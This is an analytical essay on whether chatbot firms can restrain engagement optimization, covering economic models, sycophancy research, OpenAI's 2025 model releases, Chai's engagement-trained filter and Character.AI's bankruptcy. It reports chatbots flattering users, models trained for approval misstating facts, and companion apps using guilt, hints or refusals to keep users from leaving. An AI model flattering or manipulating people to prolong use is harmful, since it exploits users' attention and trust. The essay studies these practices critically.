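If firms instead charge a fee for joining and earn nothing from attention, addictiveness only makes the service harder to sell, so they all set d at zero. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that a firm could commit to less addictive features by charging users, which supports the argument for subscriptions. But users in their model sign up only once, so the model leaves out what a firm gains from renewals.

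Users may not prefer the paid version. In the example with A = 0.6, each firm would charge about 0.067, leaving the user with 0.084 after paying for both services. The free, addictive services leave her with 0.112. They do better because when she drops one service, the extra time on the other is worth more to her if that service is addictive, so each firm has to offer her more to keep her. Ichihashi and Kim prove that the free services always leave her better off when there are at least two firms, her total attention is fixed, and using it does not itself make her worse off.

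That conclusion counts the pull of an addictive service as a real benefit to the user, but someone who stays up until 3 a.m. with a companion chatbot and regrets it in the morning might disagree. Still, the conclusion is a useful warning against assuming that a paid product must be better for its users.

### Whether chatbots fit the model

Much of the case for a pact depends on attention being scarce, which is doubtful for chatbots. People who gave up AI assistants in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues spent more time socializing, so chatbots had been replacing some of their time with other people. Most users could also spend far longer with chatbots than they do. If a more engaging chatbot mainly takes hours from friends, sleep or television, chatbot firms aren't competing for a fixed total, and competition among them may restrain addictiveness more than it encourages it. If the hours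 come from TikTok or YouTube, attention is scarce, but a pact among chatbot firms leaves out the most important competitors.

The model also assumes that people use several services. If the user could join only one, every firm would have to compete to be her only service, and she would end up with one whose d was zero. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI models whose aims differ from the user's. In its setting, several providers commit to rules for how their models will converse. The user compares the rules, picks one provider, and does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model.

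Both results depend on users knowing what they are choosing, and the second also depends on providers keeping to their rules. A real firm can change its chatbot after people have become attached to it. Someone who has confided in one companion chatbot for a year may use no other service, but they are not in the same position as a new customer comparing offers.

In other settings, people's use of several services can make it easier for a firm to hold back. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (2024) models platforms that compete for members. If people can join a second platform without leaving the first, the dominant platform can enforce strict rules without losing any members. It loses this advantage when people have limited time and spend all of it on the service they like best. A chatbot firm that cares only about its number of subscribers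 would therefore find restraint easier than one whose advertising revenue depends on how many minutes people spend on its service.

Some features make a product more useful and also lead people to use it more. A chatbot that remembers a user's allergies when suggesting recipes gives people more reason to sign up and to spend time with it. Ichihashi and Kim show that competition on such features always improves the service, so a pact that suppressed them would do harm. Firms would need an agreement that forbids guilt-inducing goodbyes but permits better memory, even though both raise the same usage figures.

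### Whether users reward flattery

The race that Bernstein fears also requires users to choose the chatbots that manipulate them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) offers some evidence that they would. El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more persuasive, but their sales pitches began to misdescribe products. Their social media posts drew more engagement but also made more false claims, including an inflated number of deaths in a news story. Because the audiences were simulated, the experiment is better evidence that training for approval can corrupt a model than of what real people will choose.

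The evidence from real people is mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The sycophantic model left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted it more. A firm that looked only at its users' ratings would conclude that the flattery was working.

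In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of choices, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Some discussed them with an ordinary chatbot and others with one the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggested they were less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

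These results can both be true. Cheng and colleagues' participants were discussing a quarrel, where reassurance is welcome, while Conlon and Schwardmann's were mostly trying to make a good decision. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that current models may already flatter users about as much as users like. If so, no firm would gain by adding more flattery, and firms would give up nothing by agreeing not to. But a firm that flattered less than its rivals might still lose users, particularly those who come for comfort.

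### When an addictive rival improves a competitor

Competition can also push a firm to treat its users better. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app that selects what to show each time a user opens it. Some content, such as an extra advertisement, earns more now but leaves her less satisfied. Her satisfaction builds up over time, and the more satisfied she is, the more likely she is to use the app again. Once she has stopped using it, she is less likely to return than an equally satisfied person who is still using the app is to continue. The paper calls this friction.

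With little friction, the app can annoy the user because she will probably come back anyway, but with more friction it may do better to give up some revenue and keep her happy. In one example, a moderately satisfied user continues with 60% probability and an enthusiastic one with 99%. For suitable thresholds between these levels, more friction leaves the user strictly more satisfied. The effect appears mainly when people already return often, because losing a user then means losing many future visits.

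A rival that becomes more addictive can create this friction, because people who try it are slower to return. Calvano and colleagues illustrate this with Instagram. At first, Instagram's long-run payoff is 12.4 if it leaves users' interest unchanged and 12.1 if it spends revenue to raise that interest, so it doesn't invest. Then a competitor becomes addictive and halves the chance that a lapsed user comes back. In the simplest version, the payoffs become about 9.4 and 10.7, so Instagram now invests in raising interest, for example by showing fewer advertisements. It earns less than before, but people use it on more than 80% of days instead of 60%.

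In Ichihashi and Kim's model, by contrast, firms compete by making their own services less attractive to join and harder to leave. Which account fits chatbots depends on how a firm can best bring people back. If it can do so by giving better answers, competition from an irresponsible rival might push the firm to improve. But Calvano and colleagues treat satisfaction as whatever makes a person more likely to return, so a message that made her feel guilty about leaving would count as satisfaction if it brought her back. The happier Instagram user in their example also uses Instagram more, which would not reassure anyone worried about heavy use.

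### The Stanford workshop

Chatbot firms do not appear to have agreed on any common limit to engagement optimization. BBB National Programs, an American self-regulatory body, has a chatbot initiative, but the closest the firms themselves have come to joint standards is a workshop on AI companions at Stanford University on 17 November 2025. Anthropic organized it with researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. People from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI attended, along with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and several research organizations.

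The resulting report, *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), appeared on 15 September 2026 with seven authors, two of them Anthropic employees. It calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", so it treats ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as possible companions alongside Replika and Character.AI. A pact that covered only companion apps would leave their users free to form the same attachment to an assistant.

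The report recommends that AI companions help people practise for human relationships, not replace those relationships. Firms would build safeguards and resist the incentive to maximize engagement, and academics would produce long-term evidence and shared benchmarks. Advocacy groups would campaign and educate the public, and governments would set standards for age checks and legal liability. The report recommends checking age once on the device instead of separately in every app, but acknowledges that no trusted third party can yet do this on a large scale.

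None of this binds a firm. Stanford's account of the report mentions no company that accepted a numerical limit or agreed to let the others inspect its product decisions. It also mentions no penalty for ignoring the recommendations. The appeal to resist the incentive doesn't remove it. In the game between X and Y, both firms could sincerely endorse the appeal, and each would still earn 0.02 more by being the first to ignore it.

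The participants also disagreed about how far firms should restrict erotic role-play for adults, how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, and when protecting adults becomes paternalism. Firms can't punish a breach until they agree on what counts as one, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree. Shared benchmarks may be the most practical of the proposals. If researchers regularly ran the same test of clingy or flattering behaviour on every firm's chatbot, rivals might notice some breaches within months. But the test would miss a firm that chose, from the versions that passed, the one that brought more people back.

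## The case for legal compulsion and the case against limits

Firms can leave a voluntary agreement or decline to join one. A government can bind them either way, so several organizations want legal limits on engagement optimization. Opponents reply that general limits are unnecessary, or that they would take away something many users value.

### Why some people think only law will do

In September 2025, the American Psychological Association's chief of psychology, Prinstein (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots were "intentionally engineered for maximum engagement" and urged Congress not to repeat its inaction on social media (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). He asked for independent testing before release and for default settings that limit manipulative features for young people. Two months later, the association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*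 (2025) extended the concern to adults and compared the design of many chatbots to the endless feeds of social media.

The argument for legal compulsion starts from the claim that firms profit from users' attention. Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, adds that firms gain when users reveal more about themselves. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, explains why emotional attachment is valuable to these firms. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. Chatbot users have much less of this kind of reason to stay, so firms have a reason to keep them by making them fond of a particular model. Goutbeek thinks subscriptions mostly avoid the problem, but this overlooks what firms gain from renewals.

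Advocates of legislation also argue that firms abandon voluntary limits once those limits cost them money. Claypool and Goutbeek both cite Replika, which disabled intimate conversations after Italian authorities began investigating it. Users reacted as if they had lost a partner, and the company restored erotic role-play for some of them. Both also cite OpenAI, which replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the old model for paying users after a backlash. Goutbeek concludes that "voluntary commitments in the technology industry erode under commercial pressure". In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state legislature, draws the same lesson from social media, where it considers such commitments "largely ineffective at addressing harms".

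The two chatbot cases are weaker evidence than they look. Neither company had promised to keep the less warm version, so neither broke a commitment by bringing the warmer one back. Replika's restraint also wasn't purely voluntary, since it followed regulatory pressure. The cases do show how quickly customers can make a firm regret a less engaging product.

The remaining claim is that users can't see the harm. Prinstein told the senators that many people wrongly assume someone has reviewed these products for safety. Even well-informed users see only their own conversations. Goutbeek points out that a model might flatter lonely people but give balanced answers to factual questions, or use guilt to keep people talking, but only in some languages. The company can detect such a pattern in its data, but users, parents and regulators can't.

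In terms of the condition p × L > G, these advocates think G is large, p is close to zero, and firms can escape any L they have imposed on themselves. A statute can raise L immediately by setting a fine, but raising p is harder. Goutbeek concedes this about Europe, where the law already prohibits some manipulative techniques but regulators can't observe how a chatbot behaves over months of personal conversation. Prinstein, Goutbeek and JCOTS therefore want governments not only to set rules but also to compel disclosure or give independent researchers access.

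Most of these advocates also accept some measures other than law. The American Psychological Association asks developers to adopt "industry-wide safeguards" themselves. Claypool accepts that self-imposed standards may often be "better than nothing", and Goutbeek wants an independent body to publish safety ratings, even without any power to punish. Common Sense Media took a harder line in *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), ruling out "minor tweaks or voluntary industry commitments" as a solution, though it took part in the Stanford workshop two months later.

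### Acting before the evidence is complete

JCOTS admits there is little evidence of chatbot design causing emotional harm across the population. It argues that legislators should act anyway, because some individuals have suffered extreme harm and because waiting for better evidence has risks too. It notes that documented harm to individuals has been enough to change the rules for other unsafe products. Prinstein likewise says that psychologists already know enough about adolescent development to justify action.

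The extreme cases involve suicide, self-harm and delusions. They directly support rules about how a chatbot should respond to someone in crisis, but they support limits on engagement optimization less directly. To justify those limits, advocates need to show that features that prolong use also make these outcomes more likely.

OpenAI told the New York Times, in a statement that Claypool quotes, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If so, a chatbot that talks a distressed person out of leaving keeps them talking when its safeguards are weakest. Engagement optimization could plausibly cause severe harm this way, though nobody has measured how often it does.

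### Why others oppose general limits

Opponents of limits argue that return visits are a sign of usefulness, which is also OpenAI's stated reason for counting them. If an adult opens a chatbot every day, the simplest explanation is that it does something for him. If it gets worse, he can try a rival without having to persuade his friends to move with him. On this view, a firm that treats its users badly will lose them, so no regulator needs to decide what counts as bad treatment.

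OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o fits this account quite well. Customers objected to a change, and the company responded within days, faster than any legislature could have acted. But they were objecting to a model that flattered them less, and customer pressure protects users only when they prefer what is good for them.

Users would probably dispute that they needed protecting. After Replika's change, some described their companions as "cold" or "lobotomized", and some shared suicide hotline numbers with one another. A Character.AI user complained that safety updates had made the characters "soulless". Claypool, who reports these reactions, sees them as signs of dependence that the companies created, while the users saw a company taking away something that had helped them. On either reading, a sudden change can hurt people, so a law that forced firms to make chatbots colder overnight could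 cause the same distress.

Sam Altman defends adult choice as a principle. Claypool quotes his wish to "treat adult users like adults" and his October 2025 statement that ChatGPT should act like a friend for people who ask it to, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". Altman's distinction is close to the one between a useful feature and engagement optimization. But it depends on OpenAI's motive for making the model warm, which outsiders can't observe.

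The fullest argument against general limits is *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. The paper is about children, but many of its objections apply at least as well to adults. ITIF rejects comparisons with tobacco because chatbots differ from one another, whereas tobacco harms children whatever the brand. It also argues that what harms one child may be valuable to another, so parents should be able to adjust a chatbot to their own child.

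ITIF considers sycophancy too vague a term for a law, since one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them fawning. It says that removing affirming language "nullifies why many users turn to chatbots in the first place", and cites a study in the journal Science in which people preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad. The difficulty of defining sycophancy is a serious objection, but the study is a poor defence of flattery, because a preference for bad advice is what worries critics.

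ITIF's other main concern is that blunt rules would cut people off from the benefits of chatbots. It calls government time caps "a blunt mandate" and predicts that children would evade them by opening second accounts. Enforcing a cap for minors would also require checking adults' ages. Like OpenAI, ITIF defends advertising as a way to pay for free services, and argues that a ban on targeted ads would hurt poorer households most. A shortage of mental-health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, and chatbots are available at hours when therapists aren't, such as 3 a.m.

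Chatbots help people in at least some settings. Goutbeek, who favours regulation, cites clinical trials in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. The American Psychological Association also accepts that some purpose-built products may help, but says that studies of general-purpose chatbots have used methods too weak for strong conclusions. The best evidence of benefit therefore comes from purpose-built products rather than the general-purpose chatbots most people use.

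ITIF does support some rules, such as requiring firms to disclose paid content and to handle conversations about suicide properly. It criticizes companions that become "sad" when a child fails to log in, and wants parents to be able to restrict rewards, time and sycophantic language. Its disagreement with the American Psychological Association is largely over who should set the limits. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots: Questions for the Record* (2025), Prinstein says that most parents have no experience of these products, and that constant agreement "is not a feature that a parent can simply turn off". ITIF would have developers give parents that option. Adults would control the setting themselves, so it matters whether they want to use it.

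### What happened when people could limit themselves

Time spent on a product measures its value well only if people use it about as much as they would choose to on reflection. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested whether this is true of social media. Their policy brief, also called *Digital addiction* (2026), describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

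In one intervention, the researchers paid people to use social media less for three weeks. They did, and they kept using it less after the payments stopped. This is a sign of habit, because using less in one period made it easier to use less in the next.

In the other intervention, the researchers offered people an optional tool for setting their own daily time limits on each app. Nobody was paid to use it, yet 89% of those who received it set limits. They used social media less than the control group, and the difference lasted. Participants were also willing to pay to keep the tool after the experiment, which they would have had no reason to do if they were already using the apps exactly as much as they wanted.

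People who cut down also reported fewer problems such as losing sleep or staying on their phones longer than they intended. Their overall well-being improved modestly.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. They couldn't measure this directly in the experiment, so they calculated it with an economic model in which people give in to temptation that they would prefer to resist when planning ahead. They used the two interventions to estimate the strength of temptation and habit, then calculated how much people would use social media without the temptation.

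Habit multiplies the effect of temptation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that temptation adds 20 minutes to a person's daily use, and that each extra minute today leads to another 0.3 of a minute tomorrow. The excess settles at 20 / (1 − 0.3), or about 29 minutes a day.

The estimate assumes that a person's plans are a better guide to what is good for her than her behaviour. If she plans to read all evening, watches videos instead and is glad she did, the model still counts some of that time as a failure of self-control. People's willingness to pay for limits is a good reason to take their plans seriously, but it can't show that the plans are always right. The estimate also relies on the model to project long-run habits from a short experiment.

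If the estimate is roughly right, about two thirds of use would remain without self-control problems, so most of the time people spend seems to reflect what they want. But the other third is too much to dismiss, and a firm that judges its product by total minutes would count all of it as success. Allcott and colleagues also found that people paid little attention to habit formation and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. That weakens the argument that bad products lose customers, since people can't avoid a product because of harm they don't foresee.

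The effect of self-control problems also varied widely, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 60 minutes for 32%. A law that cut everyone's use by the average of 48 minutes would take at least 38 minutes that they wanted from each person in the first group, and still leave each person in the second with at least 12 minutes of excess use. This supports ITIF's objection to uniform caps. The policy brief suggests requiring firms to offer limit-setting tools and prompt people to use them, or setting default limits that people can change. It also suggests regulating features that worsen self-control problems, but warns that they are hard to distinguish from features that are simply engaging.

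### What would have to be true of chatbots

The 31% figure is for social media in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home, and it may not apply to chatbots. Much chatbot use is for work, and someone who spends an hour fixing a spreadsheet with Claude may not wish they had spent less time on it. Late-night use of a companion chatbot may be more like Instagram use, or worse.

Researchers could find out by repeating both interventions with chatbot users, to see whether people choose to limit their own use when they can, and whether those who cut back temporarily keep using chatbots less afterward. They would need separate results for companion chatbots and assistants, and for work and personal conversations, because an average across all of them could hide a serious problem in a small group.

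Even if people spend much more time with chatbots than they want to, that wouldn't prove that engagement optimization is the cause. People also overeat at home, where nobody is trying to sell them more food. To blame a design choice, researchers would have to assign it at random and show that it adds time people would rather not have spent. The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned some participants a more engaging voice, but it didn't establish whether the extra time was unwelcome.

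Goutbeek cites a randomized trial with 3,532 participants that bears more directly on whether people's use of a chatbot shows its value to them. Participants assigned to use AI more often reported no measurable improvement in well-being but a stronger desire to use it. That is what one would expect if a chatbot could increase demand for itself without making people better off. The result counts against treating return visits as proof of usefulness, though well-being is only one of the things people want from a chatbot.

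Minutes of use may also be the wrong measure. A person could spend only ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot and still stop confiding in his wife. Detecting that kind of harm takes studies that follow people for years, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider funding them. ITIF and the American Psychological Association both want more research, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. ITIF fears that hasty laws will destroy benefits, while Prinstein fears that delay will expose a generation of children to an experiment.

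### The facts in dispute

The four positions disagree partly about values, especially how far the state should protect adults from their own choices. But each also depends on empirical facts, starting with how much restraint costs a firm. If restraint costs little, or earns the firm enough trust to make up for lost use, the firm may be able to bind itself. If restraint is expensive only while rivals refuse to join in, an agreement could work. If it is expensive even when every firm holds back, firms will resist any voluntary limit. The case against general limits depends instead on whether users would lose more than they gained.

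The positions also make different assumptions about who can detect a breach. A firm's own promise works only if customers, journalists or auditors can catch the firm cheating, and a pact works only if rivals can catch a cheating firm before it benefits. A law needs a regulator with access to training decisions and test results, and staff who understand them. The case against limits assumes that users notice when a product has stopped serving them, which Allcott and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

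Finally, supporters of these positions disagree about whom to trust with enforcement. Companies that made public promises, industry bodies, app stores, regulators and courts all have track records. So do customers, who have sometimes left companies that treated them badly and sometimes stayed. Because almost any enforcer looks effective when nobody has a reason to cheat, the most informative cases are those in which a company could have made money by breaking a rule.

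## What holding back costs a chatbot firm

No chatbot company has published what it loses by limiting engagement optimization, but OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users in early December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. If a less engaging ChatGPT led 1% of them to cancel, OpenAI would lose between $96 million and $240 million a year, at $8 to $20 a month each. A 5% fall in advertising income would add about $150 million to that annual loss, based on the rate of ad income reached after Cyber Monday.

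Together these losses would come to about 1% of the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026, so the company could afford them. Its managers have more reason to fear that people will move to a rival and stay there. In 2025 they had to decide several times how much usage they were willing to risk losing.

### OpenAI's choices in 2025

OpenAI began tracking return visits closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement company to count how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tracking was controversial inside OpenAI. Until then, staff had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people.

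In April 2025, OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4o on the public, and one that staff called HH clearly did best. Four employees told reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and objected that it flattered people excessively and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it.

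OpenAI replaced HH with GG, an earlier update from late March that had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and coding but also flattered users too much. Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people a day. OpenAI therefore gave up the extra return visits seen in HH's test, but kept any gained through GG's milder flattery.

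The bigger concession came in August with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October, and the Stanford lab's director said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems. But some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the message said he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental-health issues and could let ChatGPT act like a friend again. Customers could soon choose its personality, such as "candid",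 "quirky" or "friendly".

The message is good evidence that managers linked the safer model to weaker use and treated the decline as an emergency. The 5% goal was consistent with what OpenAI had told the public in August, when it said it watched whether people returned. A company can also win daily users by giving better answers or cutting prices.

The personality options are harder to judge. Someone who picks "friendly" has at least chosen that tone, whereas OpenAI gave HH to everyone because it had done well in a test. But lonely people are probably more likely than most to choose the warmest setting, and OpenAI gains if they then come back more often.

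### What the growth of Gemini and ChatGPT can show

OpenAI's rival Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT's usage had levelled off since the summer, according to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025). In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. Platformer's columnist, whose boyfriend works at Anthropic, writes that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement, but he gives no figure or source.

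The dates fit his claim only loosely. GPT-5 came out in August, so some of Gemini's growth since July came before it. GPT-5 was also a new model that differed from GPT-4o in more than flattery, so people may have disliked it for other reasons. And Google was improving Gemini. Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI* quotes Google's chief executive as saying that each person used Gemini significantly more after Gemini 3 launched, by which time the app had more than 750 million monthly users. But Gemini 3 arrived in November, too late to explain the growth that had alarmed OpenAI in October.

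To measure the cost of restraint, OpenAI would have to randomly assign users to models that differ only in how much they flatter, and follow those users for months. The test of HH came closest, but OpenAI has not published how much more often people returned to HH.

ChatGPT kept growing. It had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI announced on 31 July that it had passed a billion active users, CTV News reported. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Prime's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) puts the weekly total at 1.2 billion on 29 September. That is 50% more than the 800 million users it had the previous autumn.

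Gemini passed one billion users in October 2026 after adding 350 million in a year, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Gemini and ChatGPT grew about equally fast in percentage terms, but their totals aren't comparable because OpenAI counts weekly users and Google counts monthly users. Someone who opens each app once a month would always appear in Google's total but only sometimes in OpenAI's. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* adds that OpenAI may count someone with several accounts or devices twice.

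ChatGPT gained 400 million weekly users in about a year even with a less flattering default. The default may still have slowed growth, since ChatGPT also became more capable over that year and offered optional warmer personalities, which could have offset the effect.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at first. They had all joined after mid-October 2025, so many people evidently found GPT-5 and its successors engaging enough to use them more over time. But OpenAI left out anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days, and it does not explain how it counted people who stopped using ChatGPT later. If it dropped them, part of the rise could be due to lighter users leaving.

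### What Chai gained by training for engagement

Companion apps provide clearer evidence, because researchers have tested single changes on randomly chosen users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes an experiment by Chai Research on users of its companion app, Chai. The researchers trained a second model on signals from users' behaviour to predict which replies would keep them engaged. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the second model rejected those with low scores.

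The company ran A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users. The new system made the average conversation up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of users who kept coming back, by more than 30%. If every retained user brings in the same income, a firm that refused to use such a system would give up about 23% of its potential income from new users (1 − 1/1.30 ≈ 0.23). Few companies would give up that much while a rival was free to use the same method.

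The figure is probably too high for a chatbot firm today. Chai was using GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that often wrote dull or confused replies. A filter that removed such replies would make the product better as well as harder to leave, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. A modern companion chatbot already writes fluently, so the same technique has less to fix. The researchers measured how long people talked and whether they returned, but not whether they were better off.

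### Keeping people after they say goodbye

A reply that tries to stop someone from leaving is much easier to classify, because the user has just said he wants to go. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps respond to a goodbye and what they gain from those responses.

Researchers audited six apps, sending 200 farewells to each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges, and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers checked the apps' responses for manipulation, such as guilt, a hint that the user would miss something by leaving, or a refusal to let the user leave. They found it in 59% of PolyBuzz's responses, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's.

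The study's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for these five apps. It excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which gave no manipulative replies in 200 farewells. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. The audit can't establish whether the other companies intended these replies, which could have come from a model's training data, a developer's instructions, or training on engagement.

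The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange with an imaginary app that ended in one of these replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Only the neutral reply differed between the two experiments, and it was a little less friendly in the later one.

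| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
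| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics prolonged the conversation. The hint was the most effective, adding more than 14 times the number of messages that people sent after a neutral goodbye. In a third experiment, it worked equally well whether people had chatted for five minutes or 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that some wrote a quick rebuke and left. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user was polite.

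Pleading and physical restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit. The hint did not, although people recognized it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Concern about losing customers might therefore persuade a company to stop its chatbot from pleading, but it gives the company no reason to give up the hint, which is the tactic that works best.

Intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, though. The people who rated their intent to quit had no history with the app, so they had little to lose by leaving. A long-standing user might be more forgiving, or more hurt. And nobody in the first experiment could return the next day, so it didn't test whether the tactic helps form a habit.

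The extra time is also modest when averaged over all of a company's conversations, because most people leave without saying goodbye. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations with Flourish and 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If a hint adds 82 seconds to each conversation with a goodbye, the average conversation grows by 9 to 19 seconds, or 1% to 2% of a 15-minute chat. A promise never to obstruct a goodbye would therefore cost a firm little, unless the tactic also affects whether people come back.

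### Character.AI's limits and its bankruptcy

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. Fortune (2025) reported that the company attributed the change at least partly to scrutiny from regulators. It was also facing lawsuits from families, so the change was not purely voluntary. Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, conceded that "some users will churn", according to Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*.

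Character.AI was bankrupt less than a year later, but its accounts don't show that the limits caused this, because the company was losing large sums well before it adopted them. Bot Mutiny reports that it spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its subscription income never exceeded $2.8 million a month.

The limits directly affected a minority of accounts. State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that 2.1 million American accounts belonged to users who had said they were under 18 (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). The states also cited company records of more than 21.6 million American accounts (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). If both figures cover the same accounts, about one in ten belonged to one of these users. The true share of minors was probably higher, since children can lie about their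 age.

It is unclear how many users the company lost. Coinlive put its monthly users at more than 28 million around the time of the announcement, and the states' October 2026 filing put the figure at more than 20 million. The second number is a minimum, so it doesn't prove a fall. Even if the number did fall, adults could have left because of the advertisements the company had introduced or its switch to cheaper models.

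Character.ai's advertising income grew despite the limits. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports a rise from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month over 13 months. Because the company launched advertising in mid-2025, that period must include the months after it removed teenagers from open-ended chat. It might have earned more if it had kept them.

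By August 2026 Character.ai was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement. Lawsuits added to its costs, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without them.

A rough calculation supports this. From January to August, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff. Rijo puts computing at 45% of total costs. If that share applies to the same eight months, total costs were about $125 million, which leaves $49 million, or roughly $6 million a month, for everything else. Even if all of that had gone to lawyers, the company would still have lost at least $2 million a month without the lawsuits.

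Longer conversations may even have worsened Character.AI's finances. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that a companion app's computing costs rise with every conversation. Character.AI was spending about $7 million a month on computing in 2026, so 1% more use would have cost up to $70,000 a month. That increase would have brought in about $25,000 from advertising, or $53,000 if all the company's income had been at its peak and had risen in proportion to use. The hint at the end of a chat, which adds 1% to 2%, would probably have lost money unless it also led people to subscribe or buy something.

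### Whether a limit survives a change of owner

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would wind down the platform if nobody made a workable offer. An early bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

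Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

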